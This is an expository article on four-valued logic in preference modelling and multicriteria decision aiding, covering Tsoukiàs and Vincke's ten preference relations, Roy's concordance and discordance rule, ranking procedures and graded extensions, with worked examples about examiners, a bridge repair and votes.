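They prove that if a single statement S defines all the relations, and the language has n truth values and can express every function on them, there can be at most n(n+1)/2 relations. Of the n² combinations of values, n have both values the same, and the remaining n² − n form mirror-image pairs, so the total is n + (n² − n)/2 = n(n+1)/2. Two values allow three relations (strict preference, indifference and incomparability), three values allow six, and four allow ten. The main theorem is that the ten relations in the table satisfy the axioms and reach this bound.

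The third axiom is the least familiar. In classical logic, if x is strictly better than y, then y is not strictly better than x. The same holds for a "weak" preference, so this property does not distinguish the two, but DDT can. If the formula for strict preference is T for x over y, it is F for y over x. If the formula for (T,B) is T for x over y, it is B for y over x, because S(y,x) ∧ ≁S(x,y) is then B ∧ B = B.

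The theorem leaves open whether another set of ten relations would work as well, and Tsoukiàs and Vincke listed this question for further research. In 1997 they wrote that the axioms may not always be valid and are "not a normative axiom set". The second axiom, for instance, rules out any method that lets a third alternative affect how x compares with y.

The bound also depends on deriving everything from one relation S. "There is a sufficient case for S(x,y)" and "there is a sufficient case against S(x,y)" are both ordinary yes-or-no relations. Starting from these two gives sixteen combinations for each pair of alternatives, and hence the same ten relations, without leaving classical logic. Two-valued logic can therefore express the ten relations, but the theorem shows that it needs more than one relation to do so. DDT is a way to keep a single S.

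### Two thresholds

Preference models have long had to allow for differences too small to matter. Öztürk and colleagues call Duncan Luce's cup of sweetened tea the most famous example. A drinker may miss each small increase in sweetness yet easily tell the first cup from the last. A model can represent this with a threshold, so that x counts as better than y only if x's score is higher by more than a fixed amount.

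In 1984 Vincke and Bernard Roy, a founder of decision methods based on outranking, studied models with two thresholds. If these are 5 and 10 points, a difference of up to 5 means indifference, more than 10 means strict preference, and anything in between means "weak preference", where one cannot tell whether it is indifference or strict preference.

Classical logic cannot define this zone of weak preference from S alone. If S(x,y) means that y leads x by at most 5 points, every lead above 5 counts as strict preference, including leads in the zone. If the limit is 10 points instead, leads in the zone count as indifference.

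Tsoukiàs and Vincke use one threshold for each mark. S(x,y) is told true if y leads x by at most 10 points, and told false if y leads x by more than 5. Let x have a score of 70:

| Score of y | S(x,y) told true? (y ≤ 80) | S(x,y) told false? (y > 75) | S(x,y) | S(y,x) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | yes | no | T | T | indifference |
| 77 | yes | yes | B | T | indifference or preference for y |
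| 82 | no | yes | F | T | strict preference for y |

For y = 77, the reverse statement S(y,x) is told true because x does not lead by more than 10 points, and it is not told false because x does not lead by more than 5. The pair is therefore (B,T), so the model can now represent the middle zone.

The value N never occurs under these rules, since every difference is at most 10 or more than 5. But one could equally well swap the thresholds, with "told true" for leads of up to 5 and "told false" for leads above 10. A score of 77 would then give S(x,y) the value N. The scores and thresholds would be the same, so the data do not determine whether this is conflict or ignorance.

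Tsoukiàs and Vincke, in *Double threshold orders* (1998), defend B by describing a cautious person who begins to doubt S(x,y) before giving it up completely. That fits someone with reasons on both sides. If the 7-point lead might be a measurement error, N would be a better description, and it would be sensible to measure again. The analyst has to find out why there are two thresholds before choosing a value for the gap between them.

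In the same paper they ask why anyone needs the more complicated language when two ordinary relations, one for each threshold, describe the structure just as well. They answer that B gives the reason for the hesitation, that the model matches the way people weigh reasons for and against, and that no other account satisfies their three axioms. The last answer will not persuade anyone who rejects the axioms, which they concede "may be disputed". Their point about hesitation is more useful in practice, because calling the middle zone "weak preference" can lead people to read it as a mild liking for y, when it means uncertainty about whether any preference exists.

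### Five examiners and five candidates

In the second example in the 1995 paper, which the 1997 paper also uses, a committee of five examiners assesses five candidates, a to e, on several criteria. Each examiner may rank one candidate above another, rank them as equal or leave them incomparable.

The usual procedure first turns each examiner's assessment into a complete ranking and then combines the rankings. In this case it puts b and c on top, although they come out worst for three of the five examiners. Tsoukiàs and Vincke prefer to combine the original assessments. Their rule accepts "x is at least as good as y" if a majority (at least three examiners) ranks x above or equal to y and there is no strong opposition (at least two examiners who rank y strictly above x).

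Classical logic needs both conditions for S(x,y) and treats every failure alike. The four-valued version lets the majority supply the "told true" mark and the opposition supply the "told false" mark:

| Examiners for S(x,y) | Fewer than 2 opposed | At least 2 opposed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | T | B |
| Fewer than 3 | N | F |

The online manuscript of the 1995 paper misprints the conditions for N and F by repeating those for T and B. *From Concordance / Discordance to the Modelling of Positive and Negative Reasons* (Tsoukiàs, Perny and Vincke, 2002) correctly defines the four values, and the table follows from those definitions.

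Take candidates c and d. Two examiners prefer c, one prefers d and two rank them equal. Four examiners therefore support S(c,d) and one opposes it, which gives T. Three support S(d,c) and two oppose it, which gives B. Tsoukiàs and Vincke report the counts for some pairs, and the values they give fix most of the others:

| Pair | Examiners' judgments | Classical result | Four-valued result |
|---|---|---|---|
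| a, b | 3 prefer a, 2 prefer b | incomparable | (B,F) |
| a, c | 3 prefer a, 2 prefer c | incomparable | (B,F) |
| a, d | 2 prefer a, 2 prefer d, 1 equal | incomparable | (B,B) |
| a, e | at most 1 prefers a, at most 1 prefers e, at least 2 equal | indifferent | (T,T) |
| b, c | nobody ranks them | incomparable | (N,N) |
| b, d | 2 prefer b, at most 1 prefers d, the rest do not rank them | incomparable | (N,F) |
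| b, e | 2 prefer b, 2 prefer e, 1 does not rank them | incomparable | (F,F) |
| c, d | 2 prefer c, 1 prefers d, 2 equal | c strictly better | (T,B) |
| c, e | 2 prefer c, 2 prefer e, 1 does not rank them | incomparable | (F,F) |
| d, e | 1 prefers d, 1 prefers e, 1 equal, 2 do not rank them | incomparable | (N,N) |

The classical result leaves eight of the ten pairs incomparable and does not distinguish b and c, whom nobody has ranked, from b and e, over whom the examiners are evenly split. The four-valued result treats the first pair as a case of ignorance and the second as a case of conflict. It also removes the only strict preference, for c over d. Since three examiners think d at least as good as c, Tsoukiàs and Vincke find it more reasonable to hesitate between preference and equivalence than to declare c better.

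The pair d and e is a less convincing example. Three examiners compared these candidates and reached three different verdicts, but the result is (N,N) because neither side has enough votes. "Lack of information" here means that too few examiners ranked the pair.

Moving a threshold can also turn conflict into ignorance. If strong opposition required three examiners instead of two, b and e would have too little support and too little opposition in both directions, and their result would change from (F,F) to (N,N), even though the examiners would still be split two against two. If the fifth examiner had ranked b and e as equal, both statements would have reached a majority and the result would have been (B,B), as for a and d.

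A more basic difficulty with b and c is that each examiner's assessment uses the classical relations, which don't distinguish missing information from conflicting information, so the model can't reliably distinguish them either. Each examiner used several criteria, and may leave b and c incomparable because b is much better on one criterion and c on another. If all five did so, the committee would have plenty of information about b and c, all of it conflicting, but the model would still record N. Tsoukiàs and Vincke mention that the results might differ if the examiners reported their positive and negative reasons.

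### Do ten relations help?

Tsoukiàs and Vincke say that the ten relations may look "rather complicated" for a real problem, and that they do not want a separate symbol for every situation that can arise. They also say that they chose their two examples because readers already knew them, and that these do not show everything the theory can do. Neither the 1995 nor the 1997 paper reports a trial with actual decision makers.

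One way to simplify is to merge relations. In 1995 they tentatively reduced the ten to the four that Roy used:

| Roy's relation | Relations merged |
|---|---|
| Strict preference | (T,F), (T,N) |
| Weak preference | (B,F), (B,N) |
| Indifference | (T,T), (T,B), (B,B) |
| Incomparability | (F,F), (N,N), (F,N) |

The scheme groups (F,F) and (N,N) together again, which undoes much of the work. It also counts (T,B) as indifference, although the same paper uses (T,B) for the zone between two thresholds, which Roy had called weak preference.

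Applications often need only a few of the ten relations. The model with two thresholds uses (T,F), (T,B) and (T,T). When Tsoukiàs and colleagues compared alternatives whose scores are known only as ranges, they also needed (T,N), which they counted as indifference. Fortemps and Słowiński, who extended the logic to degrees, describe preferences with four graded versions of S (true, false, unknown and contradictory) instead of ten relations.

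Instead of learning ten names, a decision maker can probably just ask whether there is a good case for each of S(x,y) and S(y,x), and whether there is a good case against each. The answers show what to do next. For b and c, the chair can ask the examiners to compare the two candidates or explain why they have not. For a and d, four of the five examiners have a strict preference and are split two against two, so the chair needs to hold a discussion.

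The examiners' table still gives no ranking of the candidates, and a committee with one place to fill will want a ranking. Tsoukiàs and Vincke would first send the unclear pairs back to the examiners. If there is no time for that, they suggest ranking the candidates once by the cases for S and once by the cases against it, and then combining the two rankings. In 1997 they had not yet settled how to produce the two rankings or how to combine them.

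## Reasons for and against in choices with several criteria, 1997 to 2002

In his 1997 habilitation, the thesis that qualifies a French academic to supervise research, Tsoukiàs proposed three ways to get a ranking from the four values. He started from a rule for decisions with several criteria that Bernard Roy published in 1968 and that the ELECTRE methods still use. Tsoukiàs and colleagues developed the idea in 2002, keeping the two tests in Roy's rule but recording their results separately instead of combining them into a single yes or no.

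### Roy's rule

To find out whether x is at least as good as y, Roy first adds up the weights of the criteria on which x does at least as well as y. If they reach a majority threshold, there is concordance. He then looks for a criterion on which y beats x by so much that advantages elsewhere cannot make up for it. Any such criterion has a veto, and its objection is called discordance. The rule accepts S(x,y) if there is concordance and no discordance:

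S(x,y) holds exactly when C(x,y) ∧ ¬D(x,y)

- C(x,y): the criteria on which y leads x by at most q carry at least a share γ of the total weight.
- D(x,y): on at least one criterion, y leads x by more than v.

The allowance q covers differences too small to matter, and both q and v can vary by criterion. In a weighted average, a large enough lead on one criterion can always offset a deficit on another. Under Roy's rule, however, the size of a lead makes no difference until it passes the veto threshold, and after that nothing can offset it.

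The weights matter only because they determine which coalitions of criteria can win. Tsoukiàs and colleagues give the example of three criteria with weights 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. If the majority threshold is 0.7, x reaches it only if the first two criteria both support x. If the threshold is 0.6, the first and third are also enough (0.65), but the second and third are not (0.55). Weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 would let the same coalitions reach 0.6, so it would be pointless to argue over which set is correct.

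*Decision Modelling II* (Tsoukiàs, 2018), a set of lecture slides for a summer school, derives the weights of the criteria from the coalitions that should win. The client names the coalitions of criteria that should be enough to win, and the analyst looks for weights that give all of them as high a total as possible. The client should also name some losing coalitions. Suppose there are three criteria, and the only requirement is that the first should win together with either of the others. The best solution then gives the first criterion all the weight, so it wins alone.

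### Majorities that do not get their way

Tsoukiàs and colleagues argue that people who have never heard of Roy already use this rule. Their first example is a government with a small majority in parliament that introduces a bill on a sensitive subject such as education or religion. The opposition responds with mass demonstrations and a media campaign. The government will probably look for a compromise on the points that the minority objects to, rather than those that the majority cares about. The minority can therefore sometimes stop a law, although it cannot pass one, and the constitution need not mention this power. The majority accepts this power partly because it may itself be in the minority after the next election.

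They call this a regular practice in all mature democracies, which seems too strong, since governments sometimes pass such laws unchanged. The United Nations Security Council is a better example because its rule is written down. In his slides, Tsoukiàs gives each of the fifteen members a positive weight of 1/15 and sets the majority threshold at 9/15. The five permanent members also have a negative weight of 1, the other ten have a negative weight of 0, and the veto threshold is 1. A permanent member's support therefore counts no more than any other member's, but it can block a resolution alone.

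The third case is about admission to a management course. The first candidate has better grades than the second in nearly every subject but a very bad grade in management science, in which the second is excellent. Some of the faculty will say that the second candidate is not better, but that it is hard to call the first better and the two are too different to count as equal. Averaging the grades would hide this hesitation, because it would either rank one candidate above the other or produce a tie.

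### Four outcomes and two answers

The two tests can come out in four ways. In the Security Council, where S(x,y) means that adopting a resolution is at least as good as not adopting it, they are:

| At least nine votes in favour? | Veto? | Roy's rule | Four-valued result |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | accepted | T |
| yes | yes | rejected | B |
| no | no | rejected | N |
| no | yes | rejected | F |

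A resolution fails if it has fourteen votes and one veto, or eight votes and no veto. In the first case the sponsors have to change the mind of the government that cast the veto, while in the second they need one more vote from any member. The result of Roy's rule is correct for both resolutions, since the Council must either adopt a text or not. The four values also distinguish the two kinds of failure, which helps in deciding what to do after the vote.

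Tsoukiàs and colleagues keep the tests for support and opposition separate, as in the example of the five examiners. Support supplies the "told true" mark and opposition the "told false" mark. Each test has its own measure of strength and its own threshold. In Roy's rule, one opposing criterion is enough, but an analyst could require two. Neither measure has to be a sum of weights. A criterion can also have little weight in support and a great deal in opposition. For example, a product may gain nothing by meeting a safety standard but be ruled out for failing it.

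### Several levels

The separation matters most when the results of one comparison go into another. For example, a large organisation may combine criteria within each department and then combine the departments' verdicts. Tsoukiàs and colleagues find fault with both ways of doing this with Roy's relation. If the relation from each level goes to the next unchanged, so few statements survive that the relation is almost empty after a few levels. Converting each relation into a ranking before it goes to the next level introduces a bias with unknown consequences. An analyst can discuss one final ranking with the client, but can hardly discuss every intermediate ranking.

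Suppose three city departments judge whether repairing the bridge is at least as good as replacing it. The city requires two departments in support for "told true" and two in opposition for "told false". For comparison, the table also shows what happens if each department applies Roy's rule and the city then accepts the statement if two departments do:

| Departments' values | Accepted under Roy's rule by | City's verdict under Roy's rule | Support | Opposition | City's four-valued result |
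|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, B, B | 1 of 3 | rejected | 3 | 2 | B |
| T, N, N | 1 of 3 | rejected | 1 | 0 | N |

In the first row, every department has a good case for repair, and two of them also have a serious objection. In the second row, two departments have no strong view. Under Roy's rule, the city cannot tell the two rows apart because the departments' support is lost at the first level. With two marks, that support is still recorded at the second level. Tsoukiàs and colleagues admit that some information is still lost. The city's B does not show which departments objected, so someone has to keep the departments' own results.

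### Repair, replacement or a ferry

Suppose the city is comparing three plans: repairing the bridge (x), replacing it (y) and running a ferry instead (z). It scores each plan from 0 to 100 on three criteria, with higher scores always better:

| Plan | Low cost (weight 0.45) | Little disruption (0.35) | Length of service (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x: repair | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| y: replacement | 60 | 60 | 70 |
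| z: ferry | 30 | 65 | 65 |

The majority threshold is 0.6. A rival that leads by more than 40 points on any criterion has a veto, and there is no allowance for small differences. For S(x,y), repair does at least as well as replacement on cost and disruption, which gives 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80, so the statement is told true. But replacement leads by 70 − 20 = 50 points on length of service, so it is also told false, and the value is B. The other statements work the same way:

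| Statement | Weight in support | Rival's largest lead | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S(x,y) | 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80 | 50 (service) | B |
| S(y,x) | 0.20 | 20 (cost) | N |
| S(x,z) | 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80 | 45 (service) | B |
| S(z,x) | 0.20 | 50 (cost) | F |
| S(y,z) | 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65 | 5 (disruption) | T |
| S(z,y) | 0.35 | 30 (cost) | N |

Roy's rule accepts only S(y,z), so replacement is strictly better than the ferry, and repair is incomparable with both. The four values show that repair's relation to the ferry differs from its relation to replacement. In both comparisons, repair has majority support but faces a veto. The ferry has no majority over repair and also faces a veto, whereas replacement faces none.

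As with two of the examiners' candidates, N here means that neither side has enough weight, not that information is missing. The city knows all nine scores, so commissioning more estimates would waste money.

The reverse can happen too. Tsoukiàs and colleagues also define the two marks for a single criterion on which each alternative has a range of possible scores. S(x,y) is told true if the highest possible score of x is at least the lowest possible score of y. It is told false if the highest possible score of y exceeds the lowest possible score of x by more than the veto threshold. Suppose the engineers can only say that repair will score between 20 and 75 on length of service, but are certain that replacement will score 70. Repair could score up to 5 points higher than replacement or up to 50 points lower, so S(x,y) is B on this criterion. Nobody disagrees here, and the city needs a better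 estimate. An analyst therefore has to check how the value arose before choosing a remedy.

The table also depends on what counts as support. Tsoukiàs and colleagues mention the option of counting every criterion that gives no negative reason, and they leave the choice to the client and the analyst. No criterion has a veto for S(y,x), so under this option its support would rise from 0.20 to 1.00 and its value would change from N to T. S(z,y) would change in the same way. The option fits poorly with their remark that it is hard to justify a preference by saying only that there is nothing against it.

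### From six values to a ranking

The council still has to choose a plan, but neither Roy's relation nor its four-valued version is a ranking, and either can contain a cycle. In an example from Tsoukiàs's slides, seven examiners rank three candidates. Five put A above B, five put B above C, and four put C above A. Any method based on majorities therefore needs a second step to turn the comparisons into an order.

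The first of the three procedures from 1997 gives each plan a net score by comparing it with every other plan. When plan A is compared with plan B, plan A gains a point if there is information that A is at least as good as B (a case for A), and another if there is information that B is not at least as good as A (a case against B). It loses a point if there is a case for B, and another if there is a case against A.

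| Plan | Cases for it | Cases against rivals | Cases for rivals | Cases against it | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x: repair | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 + 1 − 0 − 2 = 1 |
| y: replacement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 1 |
| z: ferry | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 2 − 1 = −2 |

Repair and replacement tie for first place, and the ferry comes last.

The second procedure keeps gains and losses separate. Repair has 2 + 1 = 3 points in its favour, replacement has 2 and the ferry has 1, so the first ranking is x, y, z. Repair has 0 + 2 = 2 points against it, replacement has 1 and the ferry has 3, so the second ranking, from fewest to most, is y, x, z. The final order contains only the comparisons that appear in both rankings, so repair and replacement are both better than the ferry but incomparable with each other.

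A council that saw only the net scores might toss a coin between repair and replacement. It would not learn that repair has stronger support and stronger opposition, or that the tie depends on a dispute about how much a short service life should count. The net score discards the distinction between conflicting and missing information, which the four values were meant to preserve. Szeląg, Greco and Słowiński, in *Variable Consistency Dominance-Based Rough Set Approach to Preference Learning in Multicriteria Ranking*, show that ranking by net score gives the same order as replacing T by 1, F by 0 and both B and N by ½, then subtracting the total against each alternative from the total in its favour. Swapping all the conflicts and gaps in the table would leave the scores unchanged.

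For two alternatives on their own, the ten relations shrink to three:

| Net scores | Name given by Tsoukiàs and colleagues | Values of S(x,y) and S(y,x) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and −2 | strict preference | (T,F) |
| 1 and −1 | weak preference | (T,N), (T,B), (N,F), (B,F) |
| 0 and 0 | indifference | (T,T), (F,F), (N,N), (B,B), (B,N) |

Tsoukiàs and colleagues consider this property attractive. But "indifference" now covers pairs of plans that would do equally well, pairs with a veto against each other, and pairs that nobody has examined.

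The second procedure leaves repair and replacement incomparable only because repair's comparison with the ferry gives it more points both for and against than replacement has. If the city drops the ferry, repair and replacement each have one point for and one against, and they tie in both rankings. With only two alternatives, every point for one is a point against the other, so the two rankings always agree. Two alternatives on their own can therefore never come out incomparable, even if each has a veto against the other. The incomparability makes the second procedure look more informative, but the final order does not show where it comes from, and a council would naturally assume that the problem lies between the two plans.

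The third procedure is stricter. It puts one plan above another only if there is a case for the first and a case against the second, and then adds whatever follows by transitivity. Only repair and the ferry meet this condition. Tsoukiàs and Vincke's other suggestion from 1997 was to make one ranking from the cases for S and another from the cases against it. If both use net counts, the cases for S give x, y, z and the cases against give y, z, x, which agree only that replacement is better than the ferry. The same six values thus lead to quite different results:

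| Method | x and y | x and z | y and z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy's relation | incomparable | incomparable | y better |
| Net score | equal | x better | y better |
| Points for and points against | incomparable | x better | y better |
| Case for one and against the other | incomparable | x better | incomparable |
| Cases for S and cases against S | incomparable | incomparable | y better |

None of the methods puts the ferry above another plan, so the council can safely drop it. A formula can't settle the choice between repair and replacement, which depends on whether 50 points of service life should block a cheaper and less disruptive plan. Ranking Roy's relation by wins minus losses would have given the council a definite answer, with replacement first, repair second and the ferry third. Repair would have lost because the vetoes cancelled all its support.

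The answer is also sensitive to the veto threshold. If repair scored 30 on length of service instead of 20, its rivals would lead by 40 and 35 points, neither of which exceeds the threshold of 40. Both vetoes would disappear, and the net scores would be 3 for repair, 0 for replacement and −3 for the ferry. Roy thought such jumps unreasonable for criteria with a continuous scale, and in 1978 he revised both tests to allow intermediate degrees.

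### What theorems say about the procedures

The net score is the only one of the three procedures whose formal properties researchers had studied in depth by 2002. Tsoukiàs and colleagues write that very little was known about the other two, and credit the work on the net score to Greco and colleagues (1998), who gave axioms for it in *Exploitation of a rough approximation of the outranking relation*.

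An earlier theorem helps to explain what one accepts by using it. It concerns a single relation R, in which R(a,b) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far a is at least as good as b. Bouyssou (1992), in *Ranking methods based on valued preference relations*, proves that ranking by net score is the only method with three properties:

- Neutrality: the names of the alternatives make no difference.
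- Strong monotonicity: if a ranks at least as high as b, and one of a's comparisons then improves, a must end up strictly above b.
- Independence of circuits: the ranking stays the same if one adds an equal amount to R(a,b) and R(b,a), or to R(a,b), R(b,c) and R(c,a).

The first two properties are hard to object to, although the second rules out any threshold below which improvements don't count. The third removes circles of the kind that the seven examiners produced, but it also makes the ranking treat incomparable plans the same as equally good ones. Suppose plans a and b each have a veto against the other, so R(a,b) and R(b,a) are both 0. Adding 1 to each turns mutual rejection into mutual approval, and by the third property the ranking must not change. Anyone who thinks a ranking should distinguish these two cases has to reject the third property, and with it the net score.

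The theorem also cannot justify giving B and N the same value, because it applies only after someone has turned the four values into numbers. Bouyssou warns that the method is unsuitable if the numbers express only an order. That seems to be the case here, because B and N lie between T and F in the truth order but nothing in Belnap's logic puts them exactly halfway. The tie in the example exists only because B counts as exactly one half. If a cautious council counts a conflict as 0.4 and leaves N at 0.5, the totals for and against differ by 0.3 for repair and 0.6 for replacement, so replacement wins. If a conflict counts as 0.6, the differences are 0.7 and 0.4, and repair wins.

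Szeląg and colleagues compare five ways of ranking plans from the merged relation, using ten properties. The net score has eight of them. One it lacks is a guarantee that the plan ranked first is at least as good as every other whenever such a plan exists. Another method also has eight properties. It ranks plans once by the total in their favour and once by the total against them, and keeps what the two rankings agree on. Szeląg and colleagues prefer the net score after ordering the properties by importance, an order they describe as their own point of view. The other method resembles the second procedure above, but it starts from numbers in which B and N are already equal, so the procedure does not automatically share its properties.

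Researchers also still study the influence of third alternatives. Dejaegere, Boujelben and De Smet (2022), in *An axiomatic characterization of Promethee II's net flow scores*, derive the net score used in Promethee II, a popular decision method, from both direct comparisons and comparisons with third alternatives. A third alternative can reverse the order of two others. In another example from Tsoukiàs's slides, seven examiners rank four candidates, and adding up the ranks puts B first and A second. When D, who came last, withdraws, A moves ahead of B, although no examiner changed their mind about either. Ranking by net score gives the same order as adding up ranks if R(a,b) is the share of examiners who prefer a to b, so a withdrawal can reverse that ranking too.

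### Evidence from practice

Analysts have used Roy's methods on real decisions for decades, and Tsoukiàs and colleagues point to several empirical validations of these methods. For the four-valued version, they use the examples of the parliament, the Security Council and the admissions committee to illustrate that people distinguish support from opposition. They do not test whether anyone decides better with four values, and they call their work a "preliminary investigation".

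Szeląg and colleagues use real data, though also as an illustration. They took 49 records, each describing one airline's finances in one year by ten criteria, and tried to reproduce an order of investment risk based on ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which divided the records into five categories. They used a program to learn twelve rules from comparisons among eleven of the records. Five rules support the statement that one record is "at least as good as" another, and seven oppose it. One of the supporting rules applies if the first record's profit margin is higher by at least 11.53 points. The researchers applied the rules to all 49 records, which gave each statement a degree of support and a degree of opposition, and ranked the records by net score.

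Among the eleven records, 48 pairs should have come out in a definite order, and the ranking reversed three of them. Over all 49 records, the agreement was 0.812 on a scale from −1 to 1, so about 9% of the pairs were in the wrong order. The calculation leaves out pairs in which the higher-rated airline is no better than the other on any criterion. With a stricter version of the rules, which allowed no inconsistencies in the examples, the agreement was only 0.650, or about 17% of pairs in the wrong order. Szeląg and colleagues chose between the two versions by comparing their results on the same records, so the 0.812 is probably somewhat optimistic.

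The airline example shows that a ranking based on separate reasons for and against can come close to an expert rating. It does not show that separating them helped, because the ranking was not compared with one based on support alone. The example also did not require anyone to act on the difference between a conflict and a gap, and the net score had already removed that difference.

*Single Criterion Net Flow Using Concordance and Discordance Relations* comes closer to testing whether counting objections is useful. It describes a method for predicting bankruptcies that uses both concordance and discordance, whereas earlier methods of the same type used only concordance, and reports that it performed well against other well-known classifiers. This method too combines the two into a net figure, so the result supports taking objections into account but does not show whether a decision maker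 gains anything from seeing them separately. A trial could test this by giving some committees the four values and others only Roy's verdicts, then checking whether the first group more often asked for data where data were missing and held a discussion where the criteria conflicted.

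## Degrees of support and opposition, from 1998

In the city's comparison of repair and replacement, a one-point difference at the veto threshold of 40 can change S(x,y) between T and B, yet few clients could say exactly where to set that threshold. Two marks are also too coarse to represent sources of unequal reliability or words such as "intelligent", which fit some people more than others.

In 1998 Perny and Tsoukiàs, in *On the continuous extension of a four valued logic for preference modelling*, replaced the marks with two numbers from 0 to 1. The number b measures support for a statement, and c measures opposition to it. For example, Belnap's T becomes b = 1 and c = 0. Since an analyst assesses b and c separately, they need not add up to 1.

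### From two numbers to four

Perny and Tsoukiàs use b and c to calculate how far a statement has each of the four values:

- T = min(b, 1 − c)
- B = max(b + c − 1, 0)
- N = max(1 − b − c, 0)
- F = min(1 − b, c)

Suppose the support for S(x,y), "repair is at least as good as replacement", grows evenly from 0 when the criteria in favour carry 45% of the weight to 1 when they carry 95%. Opposition grows from 0 when the rival leads by 30 points to 1 when it leads by 50. Cost and disruption favour repair and carry 80% of the weight, so b = (80 − 45)/50 = 0.7. If repair scores 30 on length of service, replacement leads by 40 points and c = (40 − 30)/20 = 0.5. This gives T = min(0.7, 0.5) = 0.5, B = 0.7 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.2, N = 0 and F = min(0.3, 0.5) = 0.3. Other scores for repair give:

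| Repair's score | Replacement's lead | c | T | B | N | F | All-or-nothing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | B |
| 29 | 41 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.3 | B |
| 30 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | T |
| 40 | 30 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | T |

The point between 29 and 30, which used to turn B into T, now changes two of the degrees by 0.05.

The four degrees always add up to 1. T and B add up to the support b, and F and B add up to the opposition c. B and N can never both be positive, because B requires b + c to be more than 1 and N requires it to be less. Perny and Tsoukiàs impose this as a condition because, they argue, nobody can have both too much and too little information about the same statement. The five examiners are a counterexample, since three of them disagreed about candidates d and e while the other two had not ranked them.

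In the all-or-nothing logic, T is support without opposition and B is support with opposition, so "T or B" is the same as support. Perny and Tsoukiàs wanted to keep this equality for degrees, but no single graded "and", with its matching "or", preserves it. If "and" is the minimum and "or" is the maximum, for instance, b = 0.7 and c = 0.5 give T = 0.5 and B = 0.5, whose maximum is 0.5 instead of 0.7. They therefore use the minimum for T and F, and for B and N a stricter "and" from Jan Łukasiewicz's many-valued logic, which adds the two degrees and subtracts 1. They prove that this is the only combination that meets all their conditions, apart from rescalings of the degrees.

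Belnap's formulas for compound sentences carry over unchanged, so "and" still takes the smaller support and the larger opposition. For the conditional of DDT, defined as "the complement of p, or q", Perny and Tsoukiàs add the two degrees and cap the sum at 1, so that "if p then p" stays fully true. If they used the maximum instead, its support would be only max(0.3, 0.7) = 0.7 when b is 0.7.

### A vote among four candidates

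Perny and Tsoukiàs apply the method to 100 voters and four candidates, w, x, y and z:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 46 | w, x, y, z |
| 17 | x, y, z, w |
| 18 | y, z, w, x |
| 19 | z, w, x, y |

The majorities form a cycle: 83 voters prefer w to x, 82 prefer x to y, 81 prefer y to z, and 54 prefer z to w.

The support for "z is preferred to w" is 0 if at most 50 voters agree, and rises to 1 at 70 voters. Voters who prefer w to z are opponents, weighted by how far apart they rank the two candidates. An opponent who ranks them at opposite ends adds 1 to the total, and one who ranks them next to each other adds a third. The opposition is 0 for a total of up to 15, and 1 for a total of 30 or more. Here 54 voters prefer z to w, so the support is b = (54 − 50)/20 = 0.2. The other 46 all rank w first and z last, so their total is 46 and the opposition is c = 1.

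A candidate is non-dominated if nobody else is preferred to them. For w, this is a conjunction of three denials:

| Statement | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|
| x is not preferred to w | 0.84 | 0 |
| y is not preferred to w | 1 | 0 |
| z is not preferred to w | 1 | 0.2 |
| w is non-dominated | min = 0.84 | max = 0.2 |

The last row gives T = 0.80, B = 0.04 and F = 0.16. For each of the other candidates T is 0 and F is at least 0.80, so w wins. Perny and Tsoukiàs adapted this choice rule from one that Orlovski proposed for fuzzy preferences in 1978.

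The rule breaks the circle at its weakest point, but it treats gaps in rank as strength of feeling, and those gaps depend on which other candidates are running. If x and y withdrew, w and z would be next to each other in every ranking, and z would win because 54 voters prefer z to w. The rule's recommendation is also unclear when one candidate has both more support and more opposition than another, because then neither is higher in the truth order.

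Perny and Tsoukiàs stress that small changes in the data can no longer cause drastic changes in the result. This is true of the degrees, but a small change can still switch the choice from one candidate to another. The degrees at least show when the decision is close.

### Whose vote to seek

In a second example, the degrees help to decide what to do next. In *Modelling uncertain positive and negative reasons in decision aiding*, Öztürk and Tsoukiàs imagine a parliament of 100 members voting on an ethical question. Support rises from 0 at 50 votes in favour to 1 at 80. To protect minorities, opposition rises faster, from 0 at 15 votes against to 1 at 35.

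| For | Against | b | c | T | B | N | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 20 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 77 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 75 | 18 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 58 | 17 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

Suppose the government starts with 75 votes for and 20 against. If it persuades two non-voters to vote in favour, T stays at 0.75 and the extra support only adds to the conflict. If it persuades two opponents to abstain, T rises to 0.83. T is the smaller of b and 1 − c, so only a change in the smaller one can raise it. In the last row b is smaller, so the government should look for support among the 25 members who have not voted.

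This advice would be hard to get from a single number, but it does not require B and N, since b and c already show which side is holding the bill back. Öztürk and Tsoukiàs use the example to guide a campaign for one bill, not to rank several.

### Degrees that only express an order

Adding b and c makes sense only if they measure amounts. In *A Graded Quadrivalent Logic for Ordinal Preference Modelling* (2002), Fortemps and Słowiński objected that people can often say which of two arguments is stronger but not by how much. If the degrees express only this order, squaring them all preserves the information. But squaring turns 0.7 and 0.5 into 0.49 and 0.25, which add up to less than 1. By Perny and Tsoukiàs's formulas, B, the degree of conflict, would then fall from 0.2 to 0, and N, the degree of missing information, would rise from 0 to 0.26.

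Fortemps and Słowiński keep the formulas for T and F but replace the other two with B = min(b, c) and N = min(1 − b, 1 − c). For b = 0.7 and c = 0.5, this gives T = 0.5, B = 0.5, N = 0.3 and F = 0.3. The values still depend partly on the scale, because 1 − c determines which level of support mirrors each level of opposition.

A new argument raises b only if it is stronger than every earlier argument in favour. Repeating an argument therefore leaves b unchanged, which is sensible, but ten independent arguments of medium strength also raise b no more than one would.

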